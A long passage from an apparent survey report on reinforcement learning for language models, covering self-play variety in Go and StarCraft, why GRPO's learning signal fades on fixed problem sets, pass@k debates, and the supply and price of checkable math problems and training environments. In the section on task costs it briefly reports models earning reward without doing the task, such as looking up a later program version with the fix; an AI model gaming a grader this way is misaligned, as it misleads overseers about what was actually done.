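Ratings can miss such a weakness too. Suppose KataGo plays an equally strong opponent without the flaw, loses one game in 100,000 because of a ring, and wins half of the others. It then scores 49.9995% instead of 50%, which lowers its rating by less than a hundredth of an Elo point. But an opponent that could create a ring in every game would win every time. A rising rating is therefore good evidence of strength in the kinds of game that the rated players produce, but weak evidence of strength in other kinds.

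People can fill such gaps deliberately. KataGo's first defence used positions that a person had written by hand, and its developers added more as online players discovered new forms of the attack. Games started from these positions eventually made up a few tenths of a per cent of the total. A self-taught program therefore came to need a small supply of practice material made by people. Language models that write their own problems can also end up practising on too narrow a range, a failure known as proposer collapse.

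### Variety and strength

These cases support the view that self-play in games owes much of its success to variety that people added. Tesauro's backgammon program had dice, AlphaZero had random noise in its search, AlphaStar had human recordings and exploiters, and OpenAI Five had older versions of itself as opponents and randomised games. On this view, it is misleading to contrast an automatic, unlimited curriculum in games with a hand-made one in reasoning, because people designed much of the games curriculum too.

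Variety alone would not have kept the games challenging. AlphaStar's comparison supports this, since leaving past versions out of the mixture of opponents lowered its rating by 21 Elo points, while leaving out the latest version lowered it by 267. OpenAI Five still played four out of five games against its current version. Training on human recordings brought AlphaStar into the top 16% of players, but it needed opponents that kept improving to reach the top 0.2%.

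In the Go experiments, too, a frozen attacker was useful only until the defender learned to beat it, much as a model stops learning from a stored problem once it always solves it. The defender then needed a new attacker, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues identify the search for attacks as the bottleneck, and suggest finding attacks with less compute as one route to a Go program without such weaknesses.

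## Training on a fixed problem set: how the learning signal runs out

How quickly a stored problem stops teaching a language model depends on the update rule and the number of rollouts.

### Groups in which every rollout agrees

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each rollout an advantage

A = (r − m) ÷ s

where r is the rollout's reward, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely.

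Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a failure gets 0, and 2 of 8 rollouts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 8 rollouts succeed or all 8 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the eight rollouts contribute nothing to the update.

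If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the n rollouts are independent, the chance of such a group is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Solve rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

A mixed group gives a full-sized learning signal whether one of its eight rollouts succeeds or seven do. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the squares of the group's advantages always add up to 8. The chance that a problem produces a mixed group is therefore a reasonable measure of how much it contributes to training.

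Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table, because each one uses more rollouts. At a solve rate of 99%, the model needs about 104 rollouts per mixed group with groups of 8, and about 116 with groups of 32. Both numbers are close to 100 because the model fails about once in a hundred attempts and needs a failure to learn from.

### A pool that drifts to both ends

In a hypothetical training run, the model does 8 rollouts on each of 1,000 problems in every pass. At the start, the solve rates are spread evenly around 50%. As the model improves, the solve rates for most problems rise towards 100%, while those for a few problems it could barely solve fall towards zero.

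| Solve rate | Problems at the start | Problems midway | Problems late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 1% | 100 | 150 | 0 |
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 90% | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| 99% | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| **Average solve rate** | 50% | 73% | 84% |
| **Mixed groups per pass** | 640 | 292 | 36 |

Each pass uses 8,000 rollouts, so the number of rollouts needed to get one mixed group rises from about 13 to 222. Nearly all of the remaining failures are on 150 problems that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, so there is less room for improvement than the average solve rate of 84% suggests.

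Some training methods discard groups without a signal. DAPO, for example, keeps drawing problems until it has filled a batch with mixed groups. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms. If the discarded groups account for the whole difference, between a sixth and a third of groups were mixed. Late in the invented run, the same method would need 28 times as many samples.

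### Training on a single problem

The smallest fixed set is a single problem, and the calculation suggests that it should stop being useful almost immediately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on a single problem. To choose the problem, they first trained the model on 1,209 problems and ranked these by how much the solve rate on each had varied. They then started again from the original model, using one of the high-ranking problems. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and 8 rollouts per copy, or 1,024 attempts.

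Training on a single geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave an average of 35.9%, and training on 7,500 gave 36.7%.

The solve rate on the training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but the test average rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By the formula, about 10 of the 128 groups in each step would still be mixed at a solve rate of 99%, which could explain some of the later gain. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used an entropy loss, an extra training term that rewards varied output whether or not the answers are right. When they removed it in a run on another problem, the model improved little after step 150, around the time it had mastered the problem. Training on a nearly solved problem can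 therefore keep improving a model if something keeps the model trying different approaches.

What the model learned from it is less clear. When the researchers trained with the entropy loss alone, ignoring whether answers were correct, the MATH500 score still rose from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. So a large part of the gain on this test did not depend on checking answers. Part of it came from learning the expected format. The untrained model sometimes gave no final answer, and one of its responses just repeated the word "Highlight". Wang, Yang and colleagues also attribute much of the gain from the full problem set to learning the format.

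The scoring rule can have a similar effect. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as correct if any of its boxed expressions is correct. Under this rule, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 64.5% on MATH500 before any reinforcement learning, compared with 51.0% in the tests by Wang, Yang and colleagues. The two teams also sampled answers differently, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

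Adding problems helped more when the model already reasoned well. Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. One problem raised its average score by 6.9 points, four by 9.4 and sixteen by 10.5, and the gap between these small sets and the full set was wider than for the other models. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single designed problem combining several sciences can outperform larger datasets. Both results suggest that a few problems are enough to bring out abilities a model already has, but they are weaker evidence that a few problems can teach new ones.

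### The dispute over the base model's reach

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues asked whether verifiable-reward training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with solve rate p it equals

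1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. A high k therefore reveals problems that the model can solve but rarely does.

In their controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
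|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. The last 300 steps raised the first-attempt score by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on the test problems.

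Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in models of several sizes and in programming and visual problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

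Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the questions that looked guessable and saw the same pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest questions the base model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution contained correct reasoning.

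They attribute the contrast with Go to where learning starts. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, so it had no earlier habits to limit it. A language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs and would almost never earn a reward by random search, so it relies on its base model to propose sensible attempts. Training can then reinforce mostly what the base model already tends to write.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by distillation, that is, by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k, so network size does not explain why this kind of practice fails to get past the base model's limit.

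*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence on both sides. When the base and trained models get the same number of attempts, gains from reinforcement learning often shrink. But some longer runs with periodic resets, and some that specifically reward unlikely correct answers, have produced solutions that did not appear in samples from the base model. The base model's strength and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position from Yue and colleagues. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of training, in its subtitle, as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

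### Overtraining and lost solutions

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed reply, arguing that training adds new abilities but destroys others at the same time. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 8 rollouts. If its true solve rate is 1 in 8, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. Raising the solve rate further improves pass@1 but can add almost nothing to pass@256. Only problems on which all 8 rollouts fail leave much room for pass@256 to improve.

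Chen and colleagues call further training on such solved problems overtraining. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. The share of groups with 7 or 8 successes grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, much like the drift in the invented pool. After the fifth pass, the solve rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while the score on MATH500 stayed around 72%. On two harder tests, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between passes 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

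Their reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, instead of the 1 and 0 in the GRPO example, and it is not compared with the other rewards in the group. A group of eight successes therefore still changes the model, making the sampled solutions even more likely. Training on a saturated problem can then do harm, because the model concentrates on a few ways of solving it and neglects others.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows that a correct approach can become rare by chance, even under a GRPO-style rule. If an approach accounts for 5% of attempts, all 8 rollouts miss it 66% of the time, and the update reinforces only approaches that appear in the rollouts. Li and colleagues simulated a policy with 300 possible responses, including two groups of equally rewarded correct ones. In 832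 of 900 runs, one of the two correct groups became so rare within 1,000 steps that fewer than one rollout per update was expected to contain it. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered in the next 200 steps.

To remedy this, they store varied correct solutions from the base model and train on them again when the model being trained becomes less likely to produce them. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average pass@8 over six tests from 44.2% for the base model to 46.9%, versus 45.4% for plain GRPO. The gain is small, and the team tested only two small models.

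Chen and colleagues looked for new abilities in two ways. First, they tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. This evidence is not conclusive by itself, because a model with a true solve rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Some problems would therefore seem newly solvable without any learning.

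The other experiment separates the causes better. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all 8 rollouts had failed. GRPO would get no signal from these, but their rule makes the failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for other approaches. On the harder tests, this training raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. The problem set was the same throughout, so a shortage of problems cannot explain the difference.

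The improvement in reach was still modest. A method the team built on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, but its pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's on the other three tests. The method mostly prevented losses, and its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's on some tests. Stopping a different training method after 5 passes instead of 20 also recovered about half of the lost pass@256 on one test, but lowered pass@1 by about three points.

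### Fitted ceilings

Researchers also try to estimate where a run will level off before it gets there. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues measured pass rates on 1,000 problems held out from training and fitted an S-shaped curve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives it as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cₘ ÷ C)ᴮ)

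where C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting score, and Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steeply the score rises, and A is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches but never passes.

Suppose the starting score is 20%, the asymptote is 60%, B is 1, and the halfway point is at 1,000 GPU-hours (hours on one training chip). The score is then 40% at 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% at 10,000 and 59.6% at 100,000. The last tenfold increase in compute adds about three points.

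The level at which performance plateaus depends on more than the problem pool. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which used over 400,000 GPU-hours, a larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then surpass one with 8 billion parameters. A plateau may therefore be specific to one model and training recipe.

A fitted asymptote may also be an extrapolation to amounts of compute that nobody has tried. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted runs of a 14-billion-parameter model with both this kind of S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed range well, though the straight line has no ceiling. On the invented curve, the scores at 316, 1,000 and 3,162 GPU-hours are 29.6%, 40.0% and 50.4%, which also lie on a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Extending that line to 100,000 GPU-hours predicts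 82%, but the S-shaped curve gives 59.6%.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two games where a program generates new levels. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the agents' Elo ratings by about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend held well enough to predict much larger runs. Some of the contrast with training on a fixed problem set comes from the rating scale, because Elo has no maximum while a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that every environment has such a scaling law.

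### What a larger pool adds

If a shortage of problems causes a plateau, a larger pool should raise it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CUA-GYM* with models that operate a computer by reading screenshots and clicking or typing. Each task needs an instruction, a working copy of the software and a program that checks the result. Writing a task by hand takes an expert hours, so the team used AI agents. One agent built the starting and finished states, and another wrote the checker without seeing how the first had built them.

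They trained the same model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 of these tasks with identical settings. Each run started from a score of about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop tasks. The runs on the two smaller pools levelled off closer to that score. The run on 12,000 tasks improved earlier, reached the highest peak and showed no sign of levelling off. In the team's main experiments with about 10,900 tasks, a model with 35 billion parameters improved from 54.5% to 62.1% and one with 397 billion from 62.2% to 72.6%.

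The largest runs used a single random seed each, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs. Testing three pool sizes also cannot show where the benefit ends. *CUA-GYM* cites earlier work that found a similar pattern in software engineering, where performance was still rising at tens of thousands of tasks.

### Telling three kinds of plateau apart

A test score may stop rising because few problems remain that the model solves only some of the time, because training has removed solutions the model used to try, or because the base model almost never produces the right approach. Each cause calls for a different change, but the score alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

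| Cause of the plateau | Change that tests for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few useful problems | A larger pool with the same starting model | Raised the ceiling in *CUA-GYM* |
| Lost exploration | The same pool, with updates only on unsolved problems | Raised pass@256 for Chen and colleagues |
| Limit of the base model | The same pool with a different starting model | Changed the plateau for Khatri and colleagues |

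Solve rates also help identify the cause. If useful problems are running short, many groups will have 8 successes and few will have a mix of successes and failures. If the trained model has lost exploration, it will fail on problems that the base model could solve. Checking for this requires many attempts from both models. If neither model solves a problem in hundreds of attempts, the base model is more likely to be the limit, although a very low solve rate can look the same.

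Wang, Yang and colleagues changed all three factors, though not to explain a plateau. Increasing the number of training problems from one to 1,209 raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six tests by 0.2 points. Encouraging varied output in single-problem training raised it by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly added another 0.8. With all 1,209 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8%, compared with 35.9% for the smaller model. Their run on 1,209 problems stopped improving on the tests after about 1,000 steps, but the model was still failing many of the training problems after 2,000, so a lack of unsolved problems cannot account for that plateau.

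The difference from *CUA-GYM* probably comes from what each base model already knew. Qwen2.5-Math had seen a lot of mathematics before the experiment, so training on a single problem could bring out much of its ability. A model learning to use unfamiliar software has more to learn from each additional task.

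## The human-written supply: how many hard checkable problems exist and what new ones cost

In *CUA-GYM*, computer-use models trained on a larger pool of problems reached a higher performance before levelling off, so it matters how many more problems trainers can get and what they cost. Checkable problems are easiest to count in mathematics. Contests have published their problems for decades, and many have a short final answer that a program can check.

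### The published archives

The cleanest archive of hard problems is fairly small. *MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,676 problems from 1,595 official booklets, published from 1985 to 2025 by 47 countries that take part in the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is about 750 problems per year, all with solutions by the national teams. *SABER-Math* (2026), a test for mathematical search engines, used about 35,000 problems from national and international competitions, many of which are probably also in *MathNet*. Neither collection is complete, since more than 100 countries enter the Olympiad, but both suggest that the accessible stock of official olympiad problems is in the tens of thousands.

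Internet forums hold far more problems. Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) is a website where students discuss contest mathematics. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, downloaded 1,076,712 of its discussions. A language model found a mathematical question in 478,337 of them, or 44%. The team used these to build AoPS-Instruct, a set of 647,255 question-answer pairs in which about a third of the questions have two or three answers. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) extracted 580,000 problems from the same forum and kept 550,000 after removing invalid and multiple-choice ones.

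NuminaMath is larger still, with about 860,000 problem-solution pairs, but most of them are not hard. *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) lists its main parts. About 277,000 problems come from Chinese school exams, and 153,000 are grade-school word problems that a language model wrote. About 151,000 come from websites that collect international-level competition problems, 30,000 from AoPS and 4,000 from American contests. Competition problems make up about a fifth of the dataset.

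Adding these collections together would count many problems twice. Mahdavi and colleagues searched for identical text and found that NuminaMath contained 88% of MATH, a popular set of competition problems, 97% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and about 9% of AoPS-Instruct. Their search would have missed reworded copies. *SABER-Math* gives a better estimate of the combined total. It pooled about 150,000 forum problems, 35,000 competition problems and 115,000 olympiad problems from a later version of NuminaMath. Removing 17,000 duplicates left 283,000 problems, mostly at high-school level.

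Training uses problems faster than people write new ones. Users of the AoPS forum post at least 15,000 mathematical questions a year. DeepSeek's run drew 32 questions at each of its 10,400 steps, so 15,000 questions would have lasted 469 steps, even if every one had been new, hard and checkable.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model from the Russian company Yandex, describes a search through about 140 billion web documents that found 980 million problems. A classifier rated 78 million of them as competition-level. That is about 2,500 times as many as *MathNet* holds, so most of the 78 million are probably ordinary exercises, reworded versions of other problems, or copies that the first check for duplicates missed.

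Half of the 78 million problems asked for something other than a computed answer, and another 10 million had faulty or incomplete statements. Most of the remaining 29 million had no reference answer. The Yandex team had a model write eight solutions to each and kept a problem only if at least half of them gave the same answer. After this check and some smaller ones, about 1 million problems remained, 0.1% of the original 980 million.

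Agreement between solutions is a poor substitute for a known answer when the problems are hard. If a model reaches the right answer only once in eight attempts, the vote either discards the problem or, if a wrong answer is more common, records the wrong answer. The method therefore supplies problems that the solution-writing model can mostly solve already. These are useful for training a weaker model, and the Yandex team used the solutions as training text before any reinforcement learning.

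### One archive through the filters

Albalak and colleagues started with 643,374 problems, almost all from NuminaMath, and reported how many were left as they removed those unsuited to verifiable-reward training. The last row of the table adds one more filter, based on their figures for how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, solves each problem.

| Stage | Problems left | Share of the start |
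|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 643,374 | 100% |
| After cleaning each source, including near-copies and solutions without exactly one marked answer | 463,426 | 72% |
| After filters for form, overlap and solvability | 204,112 | 32% |
| With 47,010 rewritten multiple-choice problems added | 251,122 | 39% |
| Only those that Llama-3.1-8B solves in 20% to 80% of attempts | 87,545 | 14% |

Filtering removed a larger share of the harder material. Of the 150,563 problems from competition websites, 33,485 (22%) survived, compared with 54% of the machine-written word problems. The largest single cause that Albalak and colleagues identified among the competition problems was proofs. Their filters flagged 30,357 problems that ask for a proof, 22,116 with several parts and 12,688 with multiple-choice answers, and a problem could fall into more than one group. Proofs also account for about 32%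 of the AoPS questions. An answer matcher cannot mark a proof, so a large share of olympiad problems is unusable for this kind of training unless someone translates them into a language such as Lean.

Multiple-choice questions are a problem because a model can guess. If it picks at random among four options, a group of 8 rollouts contains both right and wrong answers 90% of the time, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. Albalak and colleagues used a larger model to rewrite such questions without the options and recovered 47,010 of them, including 9,019 from the competition websites.

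The team removed 4,229 problems, less than 1%, because they were exact duplicates or appeared in one of two 500-problem test sets. Near-duplicates were more common. A filter that compares meanings flagged 27,952 problems, including nearly all of MATH and GSM8K, because other sources contained similar problems.

Wrong stored answers are harder to find. Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each problem 64 times and a much larger version attempt many of them 5 to 8 times. For most sources, they kept a problem only if some attempt matched the stored answer. This removes many errors, but also sound problems that neither model can solve, which a stronger model would need. The researchers acknowledge that they probably lost some of the most difficult problems this way.

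People also struggle to check answers at this level. Mahdavi and colleagues asked ten graduate students to check 386 answers from the test set they built from recent forum posts. The students marked 88% as correct, 8% as wrong and 4% as having no definite answer. Two students judging the same question agreed only 91% of the time. If 8% of the answers in a training set were wrong, the verifier would reject correct solutions to those problems.

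*DeepMath-103K* (2025) began with 2,869,000 questions. It removed overlap with test sets, kept only problems rated at least 5 out of 10 for difficulty, and required a checkable answer. That left 95,000, about 3%, and the team added 8,000 from an existing set. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) then kept only those rated 8.5 or higher, which left 5,399. DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used set, contains about 17,000 problems, according to *MiroMind-M1* (2025).

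### A pool that shrinks as the model improves

The last filter in such a pipeline removes problems that the model always or never solves. Unlike the other filters, it gives a different result for each model. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested this by having two models of different sizes attempt each of about 105,000 mathematics problems 16 times. The problems came from the harder parts of NuminaMath and several other sets.

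| Model | Never solved | Always solved | Still useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2%, or about 48,500 |
| 32 billion parameters | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3%, or about 39,200 |

The larger model had about 9,300 fewer useful problems, almost entirely because it solved more problems on every attempt. The share of problems it never solved barely changed. Many of these probably have wrong answers or missing information, because the larger model should have solved noticeably more of them at least once if they were merely difficult.

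Faulty problems could also pass this test. One read, in full, "Which number is greater than 0.7", yet the models had matched its stored answer at least once in 16 attempts. In such cases, He and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar problems or could guess the answers. They had two language models vote on the quality of every problem and removed another 1,000 to 2,000.

Far fewer questions count as hard when a much stronger model measures their difficulty. *Light-R1* (2025) first measured difficulty with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and kept about 76,000 questions. When it raised the standard by using the full DeepSeek-R1, about 3,000 of those remained, or 4%. Both steps selected examples for the model to imitate rather than problems for reinforcement learning, but the second also required that DeepSeek-R1 answer each question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly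 on others.

Merging several problem sets does not necessarily produce a larger one. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) combined three sets, including the one that He and colleagues built. Removing duplicates and filtering by solve rate left about 51,800 problems, fewer than half as many as He and colleagues' set contained on its own.

The model used to filter problems can also be too weak to judge the hard ones. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, describes a starting set of about 700,000 mathematics problems. An older model made the first selection by attempting each problem 16 times. The team then trained a stronger model and used it for a second round, because the older one alone would have misjudged some hard problems worth keeping. Some problems that a laboratory discards as impossible can therefore become useful later, so the pool can grow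 as well as shrink.

*MathNet* gives a rough idea of how many problems remain hard for the best recent models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of the 6,400 test problems, with another model judging complete solutions. If the rest of the archive is similar, Gemini would fail on about 6,600 of all 30,676 problems under the same grading. Many of these ask for proofs, so an answer matcher could check only some of them.

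### What a new task costs

Laboratories can also buy new problems. Each problem runs in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and comes with a grader, the program or model that scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this trade for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. The interviewees worked at startups that build environments, at smaller new laboratories and at the leading ones.

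| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The price of an environment matters less if it supports many tasks. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, while a $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks adds $100. Programming environments often contain only one task each but are fairly cheap to set up. Most mathematics problems need no environment.

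*CUA-GYM*'s largest pool has 12,000 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a pool that size would cost $2.4 million to $24 million, plus the cost of the environments. A large laboratory can afford that. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. They conclude that spending on environments will remain a small fraction of spending on compute, even after accounting for Anthropic's smaller size.

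The price range comes from a few people, some of whom sell environments and so have a reason to quote high prices. It also covers only one period, so it cannot show whether useful problems are becoming more expensive, as the weak version of the finite-supply argument predicts.

The interviews show why a laboratory cannot expand its supply just by spending more. Founders said finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A laboratory needs to know, for example, that its contractors are not having a language model write the tasks. One founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

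The grader usually needs several revisions, because models find ways to earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program may look up a later version that already contains the fix. If no attempt succeeds, the builder also has to show that the task is possible, for instance by having another expert solve it without seeing the answer.

Buyers also want tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several interviewees asked for a solve rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested replacing a task with harder ones once the model solves it about 70% of the time. By that standard, a purchased task stops being useful before the model has mastered it, and a better model reaches that point sooner.

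Mathematics and programming tasks remain the most plentiful, but demand is shifting towards office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking as a share of the market. Another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but do less to improve a model's other abilities. A shortage of hard mathematics problems would matter less to laboratories if training on other tasks improved models more.

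### The compute spent on each task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) use a cost calculation in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* to argue that laboratories should pay more for each task, because running a model on a poor one is so expensive. They wrote it for Mechanize, which builds and sells such tasks, so they gain if laboratories accept the conclusion.

Erdil and colleagues start from the price of xAI's model Grok 4, which then cost $15 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) In their experience, a rollout on an advanced task took about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Assuming that rollouts would keep getting five times longer each year, they projected 500,000 tokens a year later, or $7.50 per rollout. With 64 rollouts, a task costs $480 in one training run. Laboratories reuse tasks, and Erdil and colleagues assume five runs, for a total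 of $2,400 per task.

Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 as an estimate of what laboratories spend on a task, but Erdil and colleagues presented it as a projection and gave a figure of about $500 for August 2025.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs:

| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts per run | Price per million tokens | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 64 | $15 | $96 | $480 |
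| 500,000 | 64 | $15 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $15 | $120 | $600 |
| 500,000 | 64 | $5 | $160 | $800 |

The $2,400 estimate is probably too high. Erdil and colleagues take the 64 rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published settings for the run described earlier use 16 per question. The $15 is a selling price, which normally includes profit. Erdil and colleagues defend it as the income a laboratory gives up by training instead of serving customers, but that holds only if customers would have bought all the extra capacity at that price. Long transcripts also contain files and program output that the model reads, and companies charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

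Other omissions make the estimate too low. It covers generating rollouts but not updating the model. When He and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model, rollouts took 223 of 309 hours, so the whole run took about 1.4 times as long as the rollouts alone. A run that goes through its tasks several times also needs new rollouts on each pass.

The more a laboratory spends on compute per task, the smaller the advantage an expensive task needs to be worth buying. Suppose it can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000. With $2,400 of compute per task, the totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. With $600 of compute, the totals are $700 and $1,600, and the model would have to learn about 2.3 times as much.

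Erdil and colleagues predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain report a price range that is mostly below that. The prediction also implied that laboratories would move away from large numbers of cheap tasks, including program-generated ones.

### Models that write tasks

Some teams are trying to lower the price of new problems by automating the work. *A Mathematical Forum Platform for Collaborative Problem Solving and Dataset Generation* (2026) describes hand-made mathematics data as expensive, slow to produce and fixed in size. It mainly proposes a new forum, which still depends on people to post problems, whereas other projects have language models write them.

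*SAND-Math* (2025) generated mathematics questions with answers and kept 16,281 after removing near-duplicates and overlap with test sets. A model used to measure difficulty failed on 9,211 of them, or 57%. Language models wrote the answers as well as the questions, so some of the 9,211 may be problems with wrong answers that the model solved correctly, rather than hard problems.

In programming, a computer can check more of the work. The Yandex team had a model invent contest problems from computer science papers and a list of 1,000 algorithms, then combine pairs of problems into harder ones. The team ran the code to remove programs that did not work and tests that contradicted the problem statement. It also generated 10,000 research questions that require a chain of web searches. Two strong open models answered 39% and 43% of them correctly, which is a useful level of difficulty.

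In another experiment, the Yandex team trained models on generated software environments in which they had to find, create and change records. Adding new subject areas improved results more than adding similar tasks in the existing areas. Generating tasks automatically can make each one much cheaper, but counting tasks overstates the supply if many of them teach the same thing.

Open research problems are another possible source. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) used AI agents to collect 14,056 of them, not counting near-duplicates, but a problem that is still open has no known answer to check a solution against.

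### How quickly hard problems become easy

Benchmarks, the fixed tests used to compare models, show how long hard problems stay hard. They are not training data, since a test only works if the model has not practised on it. But if new models quickly solve a benchmark they were not trained on, training problems of similar difficulty will also quickly stop being useful.

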